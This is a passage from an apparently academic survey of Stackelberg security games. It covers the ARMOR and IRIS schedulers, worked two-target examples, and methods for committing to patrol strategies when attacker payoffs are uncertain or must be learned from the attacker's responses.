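The US Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts undercover officers on flights, began a trial of a similar scheduler, IRIS (Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling), in October 2009. The main difficulty was the number of targets. In *IRIS*, Tsai, Rathi and colleagues describe a test on one week of real data with 2,571 flights. With four payoffs per flight, users would have had to enter 10,284 numbers for a single attacker type, half of them the attacker's payoffs.

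Instead, they entered 114 values for attributes of flights, such as the origin and destination cities. A confidential formula combined these values into payoffs for each flight. The formula follows a standard model of terrorism risk that treats threat, vulnerability and consequence separately. The same 114 inputs work for any number of flights, and users can still correct the payoffs of a single flight.

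This saves a lot of work, but experts still have to choose the attribute values and the formula, and one wrong value now affects every flight with that attribute. Even with this improvement, Pita and colleagues described the process of developing a game model as "very labor intensive".

### Sensitivity tests at LAX

Because the payoffs are only estimates, the developers of ARMOR tested how its results depend on some inputs. Pita and colleagues varied the probabilities of two attacker types and found that the optimal strategy for placing two checkpoints hardly changed while each probability stayed between 10 and 90 per cent. Taylor and colleagues multiplied the police's losses from successful attacks by four. The strategy stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two.

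Both results fit the geometry of best-response regions. The followers' payoffs determine the corners where the leader's optimum can lie, and the prior and the defender's payoffs only determine which corner is best. In the two-target game, the optimal coverage of A is 3/4 when type 1's probability is above 2/3 and 1/4 when it is below 2/3. Changing the prior or the defender's losses therefore often has no effect on the optimal coverage.

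Errors in the attackers' payoffs, by contrast, move the corners. Neither group reports any test that varied these payoffs, although Taylor and colleagues warn that arbitrary changes in payoffs can change the optimal schedule arbitrarily.

In a third test, Taylor and colleagues compared an attacker who breaks ties in the police's favour with one who breaks them at random and one who breaks them against the police. They averaged 161 trials for each number of dog teams and found that the tie rule made little difference to the police's payoff, whereas in the two-target game it makes a difference of 3.75 at the optimum. This suggests, indirectly, that the LAX terminals that were equally attractive to the attacker were also about equally bad for the police.

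A small error in the attacker's payoffs has much the same effect as an unfavourable tie, because the attacker then strictly prefers one of the terminals that the defender thought were tied. Small errors would therefore probably have reduced the police's payoff only slightly. A larger error could send the attacker to a terminal outside this group, which the test does not cover.

### Evidence on results

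According to the model, ARMOR does much better than a schedule that gives every terminal the same probability. Jain and colleagues calculated that six dog teams on a uniform schedule would give the police an average payoff of −1.47. ARMOR's schedules would give them 1.11 with three teams and 4.41 with six. In another simulation, with rewards drawn at random between 1 and 10, the attacker could watch a single checkpoint for up to 100 days and look for patterns. ARMOR again did better than schedules that resembled the old ones. These calculations assume the model's payoffs are correct, so they cannot show whether the experts estimated them well.

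Laboratory experiments have the same limitation. Taylor and colleagues describe a game in which people tried to steal treasure guarded by pirates. The experimenters told participants the payoffs and varied how much of the pirates' strategy they could observe. ARMOR's schedules beat uniform ones in every condition, which is evidence that the method works against people who are not perfectly rational. But the experimenters had set the payoffs and paid participants according to their performance, so the defender's payoff table was accurate by design.

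Police had inspected 285,589 vehicles at the airport's ARMOR checkpoints by January 2009. Jain and colleagues report that police detected 30 drug offences at checkpoints in 2008, compared with 4 in the 15 months before ARMOR. However, police had run only one checkpoint a day before ARMOR, and a larger budget let them run several afterward, which would have led to more drug finds under almost any schedule. Drug finds are also weak evidence about terrorists' preferences.

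Erroll Southers, an assistant police chief, told a congressional hearing that the airport had become safer in the previous 18 months, partly because of ARMOR. In a letter printed with the paper by Jain and colleagues, Southers says he is also an associate director of the research centre whose staff developed ARMOR with the police. The air marshals concluded from an internal evaluation that IRIS met their requirements, but did not disclose the details.

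### Why the follower's payoffs are needed

The police needed these estimates because no method can find the optimal commitment without the attacker's payoffs. To prove this, we only need two games that agree in everything the leader knows about itself, including its actions, payoffs and prior, but have different optimal commitments. A method that ignores the follower's payoffs has the same input in both games, so it returns the same commitment, which cannot be optimal in both.

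The two-target game provides such a pair. In the original game, type 1 gains 3 from an unguarded A and 1 from an unguarded B. In the second game, its gain from A is 2 and nothing else changes. Type 1 then switches from A to B at c = 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3. For c between 1/4 and 2/3, the defender still gets −3 + c, which rises to −2.33 at c = 2/3. When c is above 2/3, both types attack B and the defender gets −8c, which is below −5.33.

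| | Type 1 gains 3 at A, 1 at B | Type 1 gains 2 at A, 1 at B |
|---|---|---|
| **Type 1 switches at** | c = 3/4 | c = 2/3 |
| **Only optimal coverage of A** | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| **Optimal payoff** | −2.25 | −2.33 |
| **Payoff from c = 3/4** | −2.25 | −6 |
| **Payoff from c = 2/3** | −2.33 | −2.33 |

Each game has only one optimal commitment, and these commitments differ, which completes the proof. Faster computers would not help, because the input lacks the information needed to tell the two games apart.

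In this pair, the defender could choose c = 2/3 and lose only 0.08 if the original game is the real one. Other pairs force a larger loss. Suppose instead that type 1 gains 1 at A and 3 at B, like type 2. Both types then switch at c = 1/4, where the defender gets −2 if they attack B. Raising c above 1/4 lowers the defender's payoff by 8 per unit of coverage in this game, but raises it by 1 per unit in the original game. The best compromise is c ≈ 0.31, which falls about 0.44 short of the optimum in both games. Any other commitment falls further short in one of them.

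### The cost of a wrong estimate

The defender's loss from a wrong estimate depends more on the direction of the error than on its size. The following table shows what happens if the defender believes type 1's gains are 3 and 1, and therefore sets c = 3/4, but the true ratio is different.

| True ratio of gains, A to B | Type 1 switches at | Optimal payoff | Payoff at c = 3/4 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
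| 4 to 1 | 0.80 | −2.20 | −2.25 | 0.05 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.75 | −2.25 | −2.25 | 0 |
| 2.9 to 1 | 0.74 | −2.26 | −6 | 3.74 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.67 | −2.33 | −6 | 3.67 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.50 | −2.50 | −6 | 3.50 |

If type 1 likes A more than the defender thinks, the defender only misses the chance to guard A slightly more often. But if type 1 likes A even a little less, it attacks B, which is guarded only one day in four. The smallest mistake in this direction causes the largest loss in the table, because the defender could have done better with the correct numbers.

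### Changes in payoffs that make no difference

The defender does not need to know everything about the follower's payoffs. They affect the optimal commitment only through the best-response regions, so any change that leaves the regions the same also leaves the strong Stackelberg equilibrium the same. Suppose we replace the payoffs of type θ with

u′_θ(i, j) = α u_θ(i, j) + β_i,

where α is positive and β_i depends on the leader's action i but not on the follower's action j. When the type compares actions j and k, the β_i terms cancel:

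Σ_i x_i [u′_θ(i, j) − u′_θ(i, k)] = α Σ_i x_i [u_θ(i, j) − u_θ(i, k)].

Both sides have the same sign, so the type prefers j to k against the same commitments as before. Type 1 in the two-target game behaves the same whether its gains are 3 and 1 or 300 and 100. It would also behave the same if it received an extra 5 whenever the guard stood at A, whichever target it attacked.

The experts at LAX could therefore measure an attacker's payoffs in any unit, even a different one for each type. They could choose two of each type's payoffs freely, for instance by setting its worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. With eight targets and four types, they would still have to estimate 56 of the 64 attacker payoffs.

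Jain and colleagues say that a well-funded attacker's payoffs are larger in magnitude than an amateur's. If all of them are larger by the same factor, the attacker's choice of target does not change. Scaling the defender's payoffs against one type of attacker does matter, because it has the same effect as raising that type's prior probability. If the well-funded group has a probability of 0.2 and every defender payoff against it is five times as large as against the amateur, the group has a weight of 0.2 × 5 = 1 in the defender's average, compared with 0.8 for the amateur.

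If publicity gives the attacker the same bonus for every attack, successful or not, it doesn't affect the choice among targets, though it makes not attacking less attractive. If the attacker gets the bonus only when the police catch it, publicity can change its choice of target, because whether it gets the bonus depends on both players' actions. Similarly, a formula in IRIS that doubled all of the attacker's payoffs would do no harm, but one that overrated a single attribute could make the wrong flights look attractive.

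### Zero-sum games and the maximin commitment

In a zero-sum game, the leader can work out the follower's payoffs by changing the signs of its own. The previous result extends this exception a little. It is enough that each type's payoffs equal the leader's payoffs against that type times a negative number, plus an amount that depends only on the leader's action. Every type then chooses the action that is worst for the leader, so the leader solves

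maximize Σ_θ μ_θ w_θ

subject to w_θ ≤ Σ_i x_i v_θ(i, j) for every type θ and action j,

where x is a mixed strategy and w_θ is the leader's payoff against type θ. This is an ordinary linear programme without whole-number variables, so the leader can solve it quickly even with many types.

If the leader's payoffs are also the same against every type, the prior no longer matters, and the solution is the maximin commitment, the one with the highest guaranteed payoff. In the two-target game, the defender loses 4(1 − c) if A is attacked and 8c if B is attacked. The larger of these losses is smallest when they are equal, at c = 1/3. The defender then gets −8/3 (about −2.67) whichever target is attacked.

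The guarantee holds even though the two-target game is not zero-sum, because it does not depend on the attacker's payoffs or rationality. The defender also does not need a prior. If its payoff table is correct, the maximin commitment gives the defender about 0.42 less than the optimum of −2.25. If type 1's true ratio is 2 to 1, it gives the defender about 3.33 more than the planned c = 3/4. A defender choosing between these two commitments should pick c = 3/4 only if it is at least 8/9 sure that type 1 does not switch earlier.

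In other games the maximin commitment is much further from the optimum. In the inspection game described earlier, the inspector can guarantee itself only −6, by always inspecting, but it gets −0.1 in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The guarantee must hold even if the inspectee cheats when inspection is certain and getting caught lowers its payoff by 90. An inspector with even a rough idea of that penalty could do much better.

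### Why more types do not solve the problem

Treating several possible versions of an attacker as separate types requires several difficult estimates instead of one. At LAX, adding a fifth type with eight possible targets would have required the experts who estimated the first four payoff tables to estimate 16 more attacker payoffs and another probability.

Suppose the defender in the two-target game thinks type 1's ratio is 3 to 1 with probability r and 2 to 1 otherwise. At c = 2/3, both versions of type 1 attack A, and the defender gets −2.33. At c = 3/4, the 2-to-1 version attacks B, and the defender's expected payoff is −6 + 3.75r, which is higher than −2.33 only if r is above about 0.978. The defender may therefore have to know whether it is 97 or 98 per cent sure of the 3-to-1 ratio to choose the better commitment.

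The true ratio may also be missing from the list. If it is 1.5 to 1, type 1 switches at c = 0.6. If the defender had chosen c = 2/3 to allow for both listed ratios, type 1 would attack B and the defender would get −5.33.

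## Committing when the follower's payoffs are known only roughly (2010 onward)

A defender who doesn't know an attacker's exact payoffs may still know a range for them, or which values are more likely. From 2010 onward, researchers developed several ways to choose a commitment using this partial knowledge, without first observing how attackers respond. These methods differ in how cautious they make the defender and in what the defender still has to know.

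To compare them, suppose type 1 in the two-target game prefers A to B by a ratio between 2 to 1 and 3 to 1. It then switches from A to B at some coverage c between 2/3 and 3/4. As before, for c above 1/4 the defender gets −3 + c while type 1 attacks A, and −8c once it attacks B.

### Averaging over a distribution of payoffs

Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe, in *Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2011), replaced each of the attacker's payoffs with a continuous probability distribution, such as a bell curve around an expert's estimate. This makes the game a Bayesian one with infinitely many types. Let a_t(C) be the probability that target t is the attacker's best choice against the coverage C, given payoffs drawn from these distributions. The defender's problem is to

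maximize Σ_t a_t(C) D(t, c_t),

where D(t, c_t) is its expected payoff from an attack on t.

In the experiments by Kiekintveld and colleagues, treating the mean of each payoff distribution as the exact payoff often did worse than guarding every target equally. This can happen in the two-target game. If all ratios between 2 and 3 are equally likely, the mean is 2.5, and the defender sets c = 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71. The true ratio is below 2.5 half the time, and type 1 then attacks B, so the defender's average payoff is −4. With equal coverage, c = 1/2, type 1 attacks A at every ratio in the range and the defender gets −2.5.

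The best coverage for this distribution is 2/3, with a payoff of −2.33. Above 2/3, another percentage point of coverage raises the defender's payoff by 0.01 if type 1 keeps attacking A, but lowers it by 3 or more if type 1 switches. The increase is worthwhile only if the chance of triggering the switch is below about 1 in 300. A defender who maximizes its average payoff is therefore almost as cautious in this game as one who prepares for the worst case.

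Nobody knows an exact method for games with continuous distributions. One approximation draws a sample of attackers and treats them as equally likely types, but Kiekintveld and colleagues could handle only seven sampled types with an exact mixed-integer programme. Seven is too few for the two-target game, because the best coverage against seven sampled ratios is the lowest of their switching points, and there is a 1 in 8 chance that the true ratio is lower than all the sampled ratios.

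The most successful method tested, greedy Monte Carlo, gives up exact optimization so it can use up to 10,000 sampled attacker types. It starts with no coverage and repeatedly adds a little to whichever target raises the defender's average payoff most. For each sampled attacker, it stores the best and second-best targets, so it can quickly work out how much more coverage would make that attacker switch targets. In small games it found the best commitment of any tested method more than 90 per cent of the time, and it also did best in games with up to 100 targets. But it provides no bound on how far its answer is from the optimum.

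### HUNTER: exact optimization with many sampled types

Yin and Tambe (2012), in *A Unified Method for Handling Discrete and Continuous Uncertainty in Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, instead made exact optimization fast enough for large samples. Their algorithm, HUNTER, is a branch-and-bound search that fixes the replies of more and more follower types, always continuing from the branch with the highest upper bound.

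HUNTER's speed depends mostly on how it computes these bounds. Against a single type, the leader's payoff jumps wherever the type switches actions. HUNTER replaces each such payoff function with the lowest concave function (one that never bends upward) that is nowhere below it. It then adds these concave functions, weighted by the prior, and finds the maximum of the sum. In the two-target game, the function for type 1 rises from −4 at c = 0 to −1 at c = 3/4, then falls in a straight line to −8 at c = 1. The function for type 2 rises from −4 to −2 at c = 1/4, then falls to −8. Their weighted sum peaks at −2.25 when c = 3/4. This is the true optimum, so the search can stop before fixing any reply.

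The first bound is usually too high. In an example by Yin and Tambe with two types and two targets, it is 0.560, but the commitment that produces it earns only 0.506. HUNTER then fixes the second type's reply. If that type attacks the first target, the bound is 0.5, so HUNTER discards the branch. If it attacks the second, the bound is 0.506, which proves that the commitment already found is optimal.

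Each bound is a large linear programme, but it splits into one small problem per type, linked only by the leader's commitment. HUNTER can reuse the constraints it generates for one branch in the branches below it, because they remain valid there. With five actions per player, HUNTER solved games with 50 types in about 18 seconds on average, while DOBSS and HBGS could not finish within an hour. With 200 types, it took about 19 minutes and examined roughly 5,300 branches, although such a game has about 6 × 10^139 response profiles.

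The samples can also include errors in how guards carry out the planned coverage and how attackers perceive it. Yin and Tambe proved that any such error that is linear in the commitment has the same effect as a change in the payoff tables, so each sampled combination of errors and payoffs becomes another type.

They tested this on 30 random games with five targets, one guard, and errors of up to 0.1 in both coverage and observation. With 100 samples, HUNTER beat two worst-case methods in every game. Those methods averaged about −5, and HUNTER's average was higher by 0.8 and 0.9. However, the test compared average payoffs, which HUNTER maximizes. The other two methods are designed to limit losses in bad cases, which the test didn't measure.

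### Guaranteeing a payoff over a range

Experts may find it easier to give a range for a payoff than a whole distribution. Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013), in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, assume that the defender knows only a lower and an upper limit for each of the attacker's payoffs. The defender chooses its coverage C to

maximize the minimum of D(t, c_t) over all targets t in Λ(C),

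where Λ(C) is the set of targets that could be the attacker's best choice for some payoffs within the limits. To find this set, one computes the lowest and highest expected payoff that each target could give the attacker. If R is the largest of the lowest values, the attacker can always get at least R, so it might attack t only if t's highest value is R or more.

The same idea works for type 1 in the two-target game if the defender keeps its prior over the two types. For c between 1/4 and 2/3, type 1 attacks A whatever its ratio, and the defender gets −3 + c. Above 2/3, the worst case is that type 1 attacks B. The defender should therefore set c at 2/3, or just below it to avoid relying on a favourable tie. This guarantees about −2.33, whereas the maximin commitment guarantees only −2.67. Knowing the ratio would gain the defender at most another 0.08.

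The upper end of the range makes no difference to this result. The guarantee depends only on the lowest ratio the defender considers possible:

| Lowest possible ratio | Coverage of A | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 0.75 | −2.25 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.67 | −2.33 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.50 | −2.50 |
| 1 to 2 or lower | 0.33 | −2.67 |

In the last row, the range is too wide to help, and the defender is back at the maximin commitment.

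Separate ranges for each payoff can also waste information. Suppose an expert is certain that type 1's gains from A and B are in the ratio 3 to 1 but unsure of their scale, so they might be anything from 3 and 1 to 6 and 2. The scale doesn't affect which target type 1 attacks. But a defender who records ranges of 3 to 6 for A and 1 to 2 for B has to allow for gains of 3 and 2, a ratio of only 1.5 to 1, which needlessly lowers the defender's guarantee from −2.25 to −2.40. Experts should therefore fix the scale of the payoffs before they state any ranges.

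Kiekintveld and colleagues find the best guarantee by binary search. To test whether the defender can guarantee −3, for instance, their algorithm gives each target just enough coverage to ensure either that an attack there leaves the defender with at least −3 or that the attacker never prefers it. It does this with each target in turn as the one that determines R, checking whether the total coverage exceeds the number of guards. The running time grows with the square of the number of targets. The algorithm solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time a mixed-integer programme took for 300.

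The fast algorithm doesn't contradict the result of Letchford and colleagues that finding the best guarantee from payoff bounds is NP-hard, because their result is about general games. The algorithm applies to security games with a single attacker and guards who can each cover any target. In these games, it avoids the rapid growth in the number of types described earlier, because the defender needs only a lower and an upper bound for each payoff.

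In 200 random games, Kiekintveld and colleagues found that the guarantee only slightly reduced the defender's payoff against an attacker with exactly the expected payoffs, even as they widened the ranges. They also used ranges as a quick substitute for distributions, centring each range on the mean. This beat greedy Monte Carlo when the true distributions were uniform and did slightly worse when they were bell curves, though they used the best-performing range width for each setting.

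A distributionally robust commitment maximizes the defender's average payoff under the least favourable distribution in a set of plausible ones, such as all those close to its best estimate. This is the ordinary Bayesian problem if the set contains a single distribution, and the worst-case problem if it contains every distribution over the range. In the earlier example with two possible ratios, c = 3/4 was the better choice only if the defender was at least 97.8 per cent sure of the 3-to-1 ratio. A defender who knows only that this probability is between 95 and 99 per cent has to assume 95, and should choose c = 2/3.

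### Minimizing regret, and deciding what to ask

Maximizing its guaranteed payoff can lead the defender to place guards where they do little good. *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with one guard, three targets and very wide ranges for the attacker's payoffs. The defender gets −7 from an attack on target 1 if it is unguarded and −6 if it is guarded. At target 2 the payoffs are −6 and 5, and at target 3 they are −5 and 3. The best guarantee is −6, which requires keeping the guard at target 1 permanently, where it improves the defender's payoff by only 1.

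They propose minimizing regret, which is the difference between what the defender gets and what it could have got if it had known the attacker's payoffs. If v(x, u) is the defender's payoff from commitment x when the attacker's payoffs are u, the problem is to

minimize over x the maximum over u of [max_x′ v(x′, u) − v(x, u)].

In the example, always guarding target 1 can leave the defender 11 short of the best payoff it could have achieved. The commitment with the smallest maximum regret covers the three targets with probabilities 0.34, 0.44 and 0.22, and leaves the defender at most 6.2 short. However, its guaranteed payoff is lower, at about −6.66.

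When type 1's ratio is between 2:1 and 3:1, this criterion also selects c = 2/3, with a regret of at most 0.08. The answers differ if the ratio could be anywhere from 1:3 to 3:1. The maximin commitment, c = 1/3, then gives the best guarantee but can fall 0.67 short of the optimum. The compromise described earlier, c ≈ 0.31, has the smallest maximum regret, 0.44, and lowers the guarantee by only 0.03.

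Regret is hard to compute because there are infinitely many possible payoffs and rival commitments. The algorithm by Nguyen and colleagues starts with a sample of these, finds the best commitment for that sample, then searches for the payoffs at which this commitment has the most regret. It adds them to the sample and repeats until the regret stops growing. With 50 targets this took about ten minutes, much longer than the binary search for a guarantee.

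The defender can also use maximum regret to decide which payoffs to investigate. Nguyen and colleagues consider an expert who can say whether the attacker's payoffs at a given target are above or below the middle of their ranges. In the two-target game, the defender could ask whether type 1's ratio is above 2.5. If it is, the defender can raise c to 0.71 and cut its maximum regret from 0.08 to 0.04. If it isn't, c stays at 2/3 and the maximum regret falls to 0.05. Asking more about type 2 would not help, since it attacks B at this coverage anyway.

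Of several rules for choosing the next question tested in randomly generated games, the most effective computes the average reduction in regret over all possible answers. It was about 20 times slower than the others with five targets and impractical with 20. Another rule needs less computation because it considers only answers that would eliminate the payoffs currently responsible for the maximum regret. With 20 targets, it reduced regret much faster than random questions did.

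### Attackers who choose nearly the best reply

The methods so far assume that the attacker always picks its best target. People often don't, and the defender may not be able to distinguish an attacker who makes small mistakes from one whose payoffs differ slightly from the estimate. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, extended DOBSS to allow for attackers who make mistakes. Their programme, COBRA (Combined Observability and Rationality Assumption), assumes that a follower may choose any action whose expected payoff is within ε of its best, and prepares for the one that is worst for the leader:

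maximize Σ_θ μ_θ γ_θ

subject to γ_θ ≤ Σ_i x_i v_θ(i, j) for every type θ and every action j within ε of θ's best response.

If ε is zero, COBRA gives the same result as DOBSS, including breaking ties in the leader's favour. If ε is more than twice the largest absolute follower payoff, every follower action counts as nearly best, so COBRA gives the maximin commitment.

Suppose type 1 gains 3 at A and 1 at B, and ε is 0.2. Type 1 prefers A to B by 3 − 4c, so c must be at most 0.7 to keep this margin at 0.2 or more, and the defender gets −2.30. The same commitment protects the defender if every entry in type 1's payoff table could be wrong by up to 0.1, because errors of 0.1 in opposite directions reduce the margin by 0.2. For this reason, the 2011 study of payoff distributions used BRASS, a close relative of COBRA, to handle uncertain payoffs.

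In this example, the margin lowers the defender's payoff by ε/4. Gan, Han and colleagues proved in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) that, under a mild condition, the loss from a small margin is at most proportional to the margin, whatever causes the follower's imperfect replies. But they also showed that approximating the best such commitment to high accuracy is NP-hard, even with a single follower type.

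COBRA's second adjustment makes the leader bolder. Psychologists have found that people who know little about a set of events tend to treat them as equally likely, and are slow to abandon this assumption. COBRA therefore assumes that a follower who faces n possible leader actions perceives the probability of action i as

x′_i = α/n + (1 − α) x_i,

where α is larger for followers who have observed less. With α = 0.2, type 1 perceives coverage of 0.81 as 0.75. The defender can then guard A more heavily and get −2.19, which is better than the strong Stackelberg payoff. If type 1 actually perceives the coverage correctly, it attacks B and the defender gets −6.5.

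### The experiments with human attackers

Pita and colleagues tested COBRA on 218 people, who played 2,960 games in total. In each game, three pirates guarded eight doors according to a mixed strategy, and the participant chose one door to rob. The main experiment used engineering students, four payoff tables and six ways of choosing the pirates' strategy. Participants either saw the pirates' positions in zero, five or 20 earlier rounds, or were told the exact coverage of every door. Each point they won or lost was worth 15 cents.

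In three of the payoff tables, small deviations from the best reply hurt the pirates badly. In the first of these, DOBSS predicted a payoff of 0.39 for the pirates, COBRA without anchoring predicted −0.36, and the maximin commitment guaranteed −1.63. But even when participants knew the exact coverage, only 12.5 per cent chose a door that gave the pirates at least the payoff DOBSS had predicted, compared with 70 per cent for COBRA. The average payoff with DOBSS was −2.19, lower than with the maximin commitment. A version of COBRA with α fixed at 0.37 averaged −0.33.

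The results were less clear for the other payoff tables. In the third, where deviations hurt the defender less, DOBSS beat every version of COBRA in the main experiment when participants knew the coverage. COBRA did better, scoring −1.35 to DOBSS's −1.50, only after Pita and colleagues tried another value of α on 40 new participants. The fourth table was zero-sum, so a deviation could only help the defender, and allowing for near-best replies made no difference.

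The best value of α was also hard to predict. For participants who had seen nothing, α = 1 was best in all four games, as the theory suggests. For those who knew the exact coverage, α should have been 0 in theory, but intermediate values worked best in the three games that weren't zero-sum, possibly because people find complicated mixed strategies hard to evaluate even when they can see all the probabilities. In practice, a defender would have to choose α and ε without testing them on its actual attackers in a laboratory.

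### Modelling the attacker's mistakes

COBRA treats all replies within the margin alike and ignores all others. Quantal-response models assume instead that every reply is possible but that better ones are more likely. In the usual form, an attacker with expected payoff U_t from target t attacks it with probability

q_t = exp(λ U_t) / Σ_s exp(λ U_s).

If λ is zero, the attacker chooses at random. As λ grows, its choice approaches the best response. The defender maximizes its average payoff, Σ_t q_t D(t, c_t). If there are several attacker types, each type has a separate sum.

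If both types in the two-target game have λ = 5 and type 1's gains are 3 and 1, the strong Stackelberg coverage of 3/4 yields the defender about −4.13, because type 1 attacks B half the time. The best coverage is about 0.56, which yields −2.48. Quantal response requires more payoff information than exact best response does. Doubling all of an attacker's payoffs leaves its best response unchanged, but changes its quantal response as much as doubling λ would. The defender therefore has to know the scale of the payoffs relative to λ. Researchers usually estimate λ from people's choices in experiments.

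Researchers disagreed about whether modelling human decisions was worthwhile. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, argued for robust optimization instead. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, acknowledge that a robust algorithm called MATCH beat the leading model-based method. They then outperformed MATCH with a better model, in which people weigh a target's coverage, reward and penalty separately instead of calculating an expected payoff.

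A model that fits past attacks well may not predict later ones. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticizes earlier models for ignoring how attackers adapt after their successes and failures.

### How much protection the caution buys

The following table shows how these methods perform in the two-target game if the information about type 1 is wrong. The last column gives the defender's payoff if the true ratio is 1.5 to 1 and both types choose their best responses. All the methods except maximin also use the prior and some information about type 2.

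| Method | What the defender must know about type 1 | Coverage of A | Expected or guaranteed payoff | Payoff if the ratio is 1.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Stackelberg equilibrium | Exact ratio, 3 to 1 | 0.75 | −2.25 | −6.00 |
| Near-best replies, ε = 0.2 | Gains of 3 and 1, and a margin | 0.70 | −2.30 | −5.60 |
| Average, guarantee or regret | Distribution or range, from 2 to 3 | 0.67 | −2.33 | −5.33 |
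| Quantal response, λ = 5 | Gains of 3 and 1, and λ | 0.56 | −2.48 | −2.44 |
| Maximin | Nothing | 0.33 | −2.67 | −2.67 |

The methods in the second and third rows reduce the defender's payoff only slightly, but they offer almost no protection against a ratio outside the range they allow for. The quantal-response commitment does well because a λ of 5 implies frequent mistakes, which keeps coverage far from the switching point. With a much larger λ, coverage would be close to 3/4 and the commitment would fail like the others. A defender who extends the range down to 1.5 to 1 can guarantee −2.40 by setting c = 0.6, only 0.07 less than before, but must first suspect that the ratio could be that low.

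## Learning the follower's payoffs from its responses (2009 to 2026)

A defender who meets the same kind of attacker many times can learn from its replies instead of relying on estimates. Letchford and colleagues first studied this problem in 2009. In their model, the leader knows its own payoffs but none of the follower's. It makes a series of queries, each time committing to a different mixed strategy and observing the follower's reply.

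Each reply shows which best-response region the commitment lies in, and so narrows down where the borders between regions can be. Once the leader knows the borders, it can solve one linear programme per region, as it would if it knew the follower's payoffs. The leader can't learn the scale of those payoffs from the replies, but doesn't need it.

### Binary search with one attacker type

Suppose type 1 is the only attacker in the two-target game, and it gains 2 from an unguarded A and 1 from an unguarded B. It switches from A to B at coverage 2/3, but the defender knows only that the switching point is somewhere between 0 and 1. An attack on A at coverage c means that the switching point is c or higher, and an attack on B means that it is c or lower. The defender can therefore keep trying the middle of the remaining interval:

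| Query | Coverage of A | Attack | Defender's payoff | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | A | −2.00 | 0.500 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.750 | B | −6.00 | 0.500 to 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.625 | A | −1.50 | 0.625 to 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.688 | B | −5.50 | 0.625 to 0.688 |
| 5 | 0.656 | A | −1.38 | 0.656 to 0.688 |
| 6 | 0.672 | B | −5.38 | 0.656 to 0.672 |

Every query halves the interval, so after k queries the defender knows the switching point to within 2^−k. If it then commits at the lower end, type 1 attacks A and the defender gets −4(1 − c). This payoff is below the optimum by 4 times the distance from the lower end to the switching point, so the loss is at most 4 × 2^−k. After six queries this bound is 0.0625 per round, and the actual loss is about 0.04.

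The defender loses much more during the queries themselves. The six payoffs add up to −21.75, while a defender who knew the switching point would have got −8 in total. The difference of 13.75 is the Stackelberg regret of these six rounds, and nearly all of it comes from the three attacks on B.

A seventh query, at 0.664, might not be worthwhile. If type 1 attacks A, the defender can raise its payoff by about 0.03 in every later round. If type 1 attacks B, the defender immediately loses about 4 and the lower end of the interval does not move. If both replies are equally likely, the query is worthwhile only if about 125 or more rounds remain.

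The defender can find the switching point exactly if it knows that the attacker's payoffs are simple numbers. Suppose both gains are whole numbers from 1 to 10. The switching point is then a fraction with a denominator of at most 20, and any two such fractions are at least 1/380 apart. After nine queries the interval has length 1/512, so it contains only one such fraction. General algorithms likewise assume that each payoff takes at most L bits to write down, and they need more queries as L grows.

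### Finding the borders in larger games

With more than two leader actions, a border is a line or a plane instead of a single point. With more than two follower actions, the leader may not even know which actions the follower would ever choose. The algorithm by Letchford and colleagues handles both problems:

1. It tries random commitments until it has found at least one commitment in every sufficiently large region.
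2. For each follower action, it keeps an overestimate of the action's region, which at first is the whole space of commitments.
3. If two overestimates overlap, it queries a commitment in the overlap. The reply differs from at least one of the two actions, so a new border must lie between this commitment and the known commitment in that action's region. Binary search finds a point on the border.
4. Further binary searches close to that point find enough other points to determine the whole border. The algorithm then trims the overestimates and returns to step 3.

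The leader must query in the overlap because a search directly between two known commitments can pass through a third region and find only borders the leader already knows.

The first step can be slow, because if an action's region takes up a thousandth of the space, it takes about a thousand random commitments to hit it. Letchford and colleagues set a minimum size and ignore smaller regions, arguing that solutions there would be too unstable. But Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* that the smallest region can be exponentially small in L, even if the leader has only two actions, in which case the algorithm is no better than trying everything.

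### Learning in security games

In security games, the leader can have trillions of actions, and the number of queries grows with the number of actions. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, therefore search among coverages, each described by just one number per target.

For each target, their algorithm looks for the defender's best coverage at which the attacker still chooses that target. It does this without reconstructing the borders, using a random walk inside the target's region that increasingly favours coverages with a high payoff for the defender. Before each step, a query shows whether the attacker would still choose the same target.

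To start the walk, the defender needs a coverage in the region, and random trials could take exponentially long to find one. Blum and colleagues instead give little or no protection to every target the attacker has not yet chosen. If the attacker then attacks one of these targets, the defender has a starting point in a new region. The defender gains nothing by guarding a target that the attacker ignores even when it is unguarded.

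Peng and colleagues later found a simpler method that needs far fewer queries. Suppose the attacker has so far attacked only some of the targets, and the defender has worked out the borders between their regions. For each target t in this group, the defender guards t as heavily as possible while keeping it the attacker's favourite in the group, and leaves all targets outside the group unguarded. This makes t as unattractive as possible compared with the targets outside the group. If the attacker still chooses t, it would choose t over those targets everywhere in t's region, so one query is enough to check that region. The method requires that the attacker's payoff from a target depends only on that target's own coverage, and that guards who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset, both of which hold in security games.

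For eight targets and 10-bit payoffs, Blum and colleagues' formula gives about 7 million queries and Peng and colleagues' formula gives about 5,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Neither formula includes computing time. Computing the optimal commitment can still be NP-hard when the guards' schedules are complicated, even if the attacker's payoffs are known.

### Why general games can need exponentially many queries

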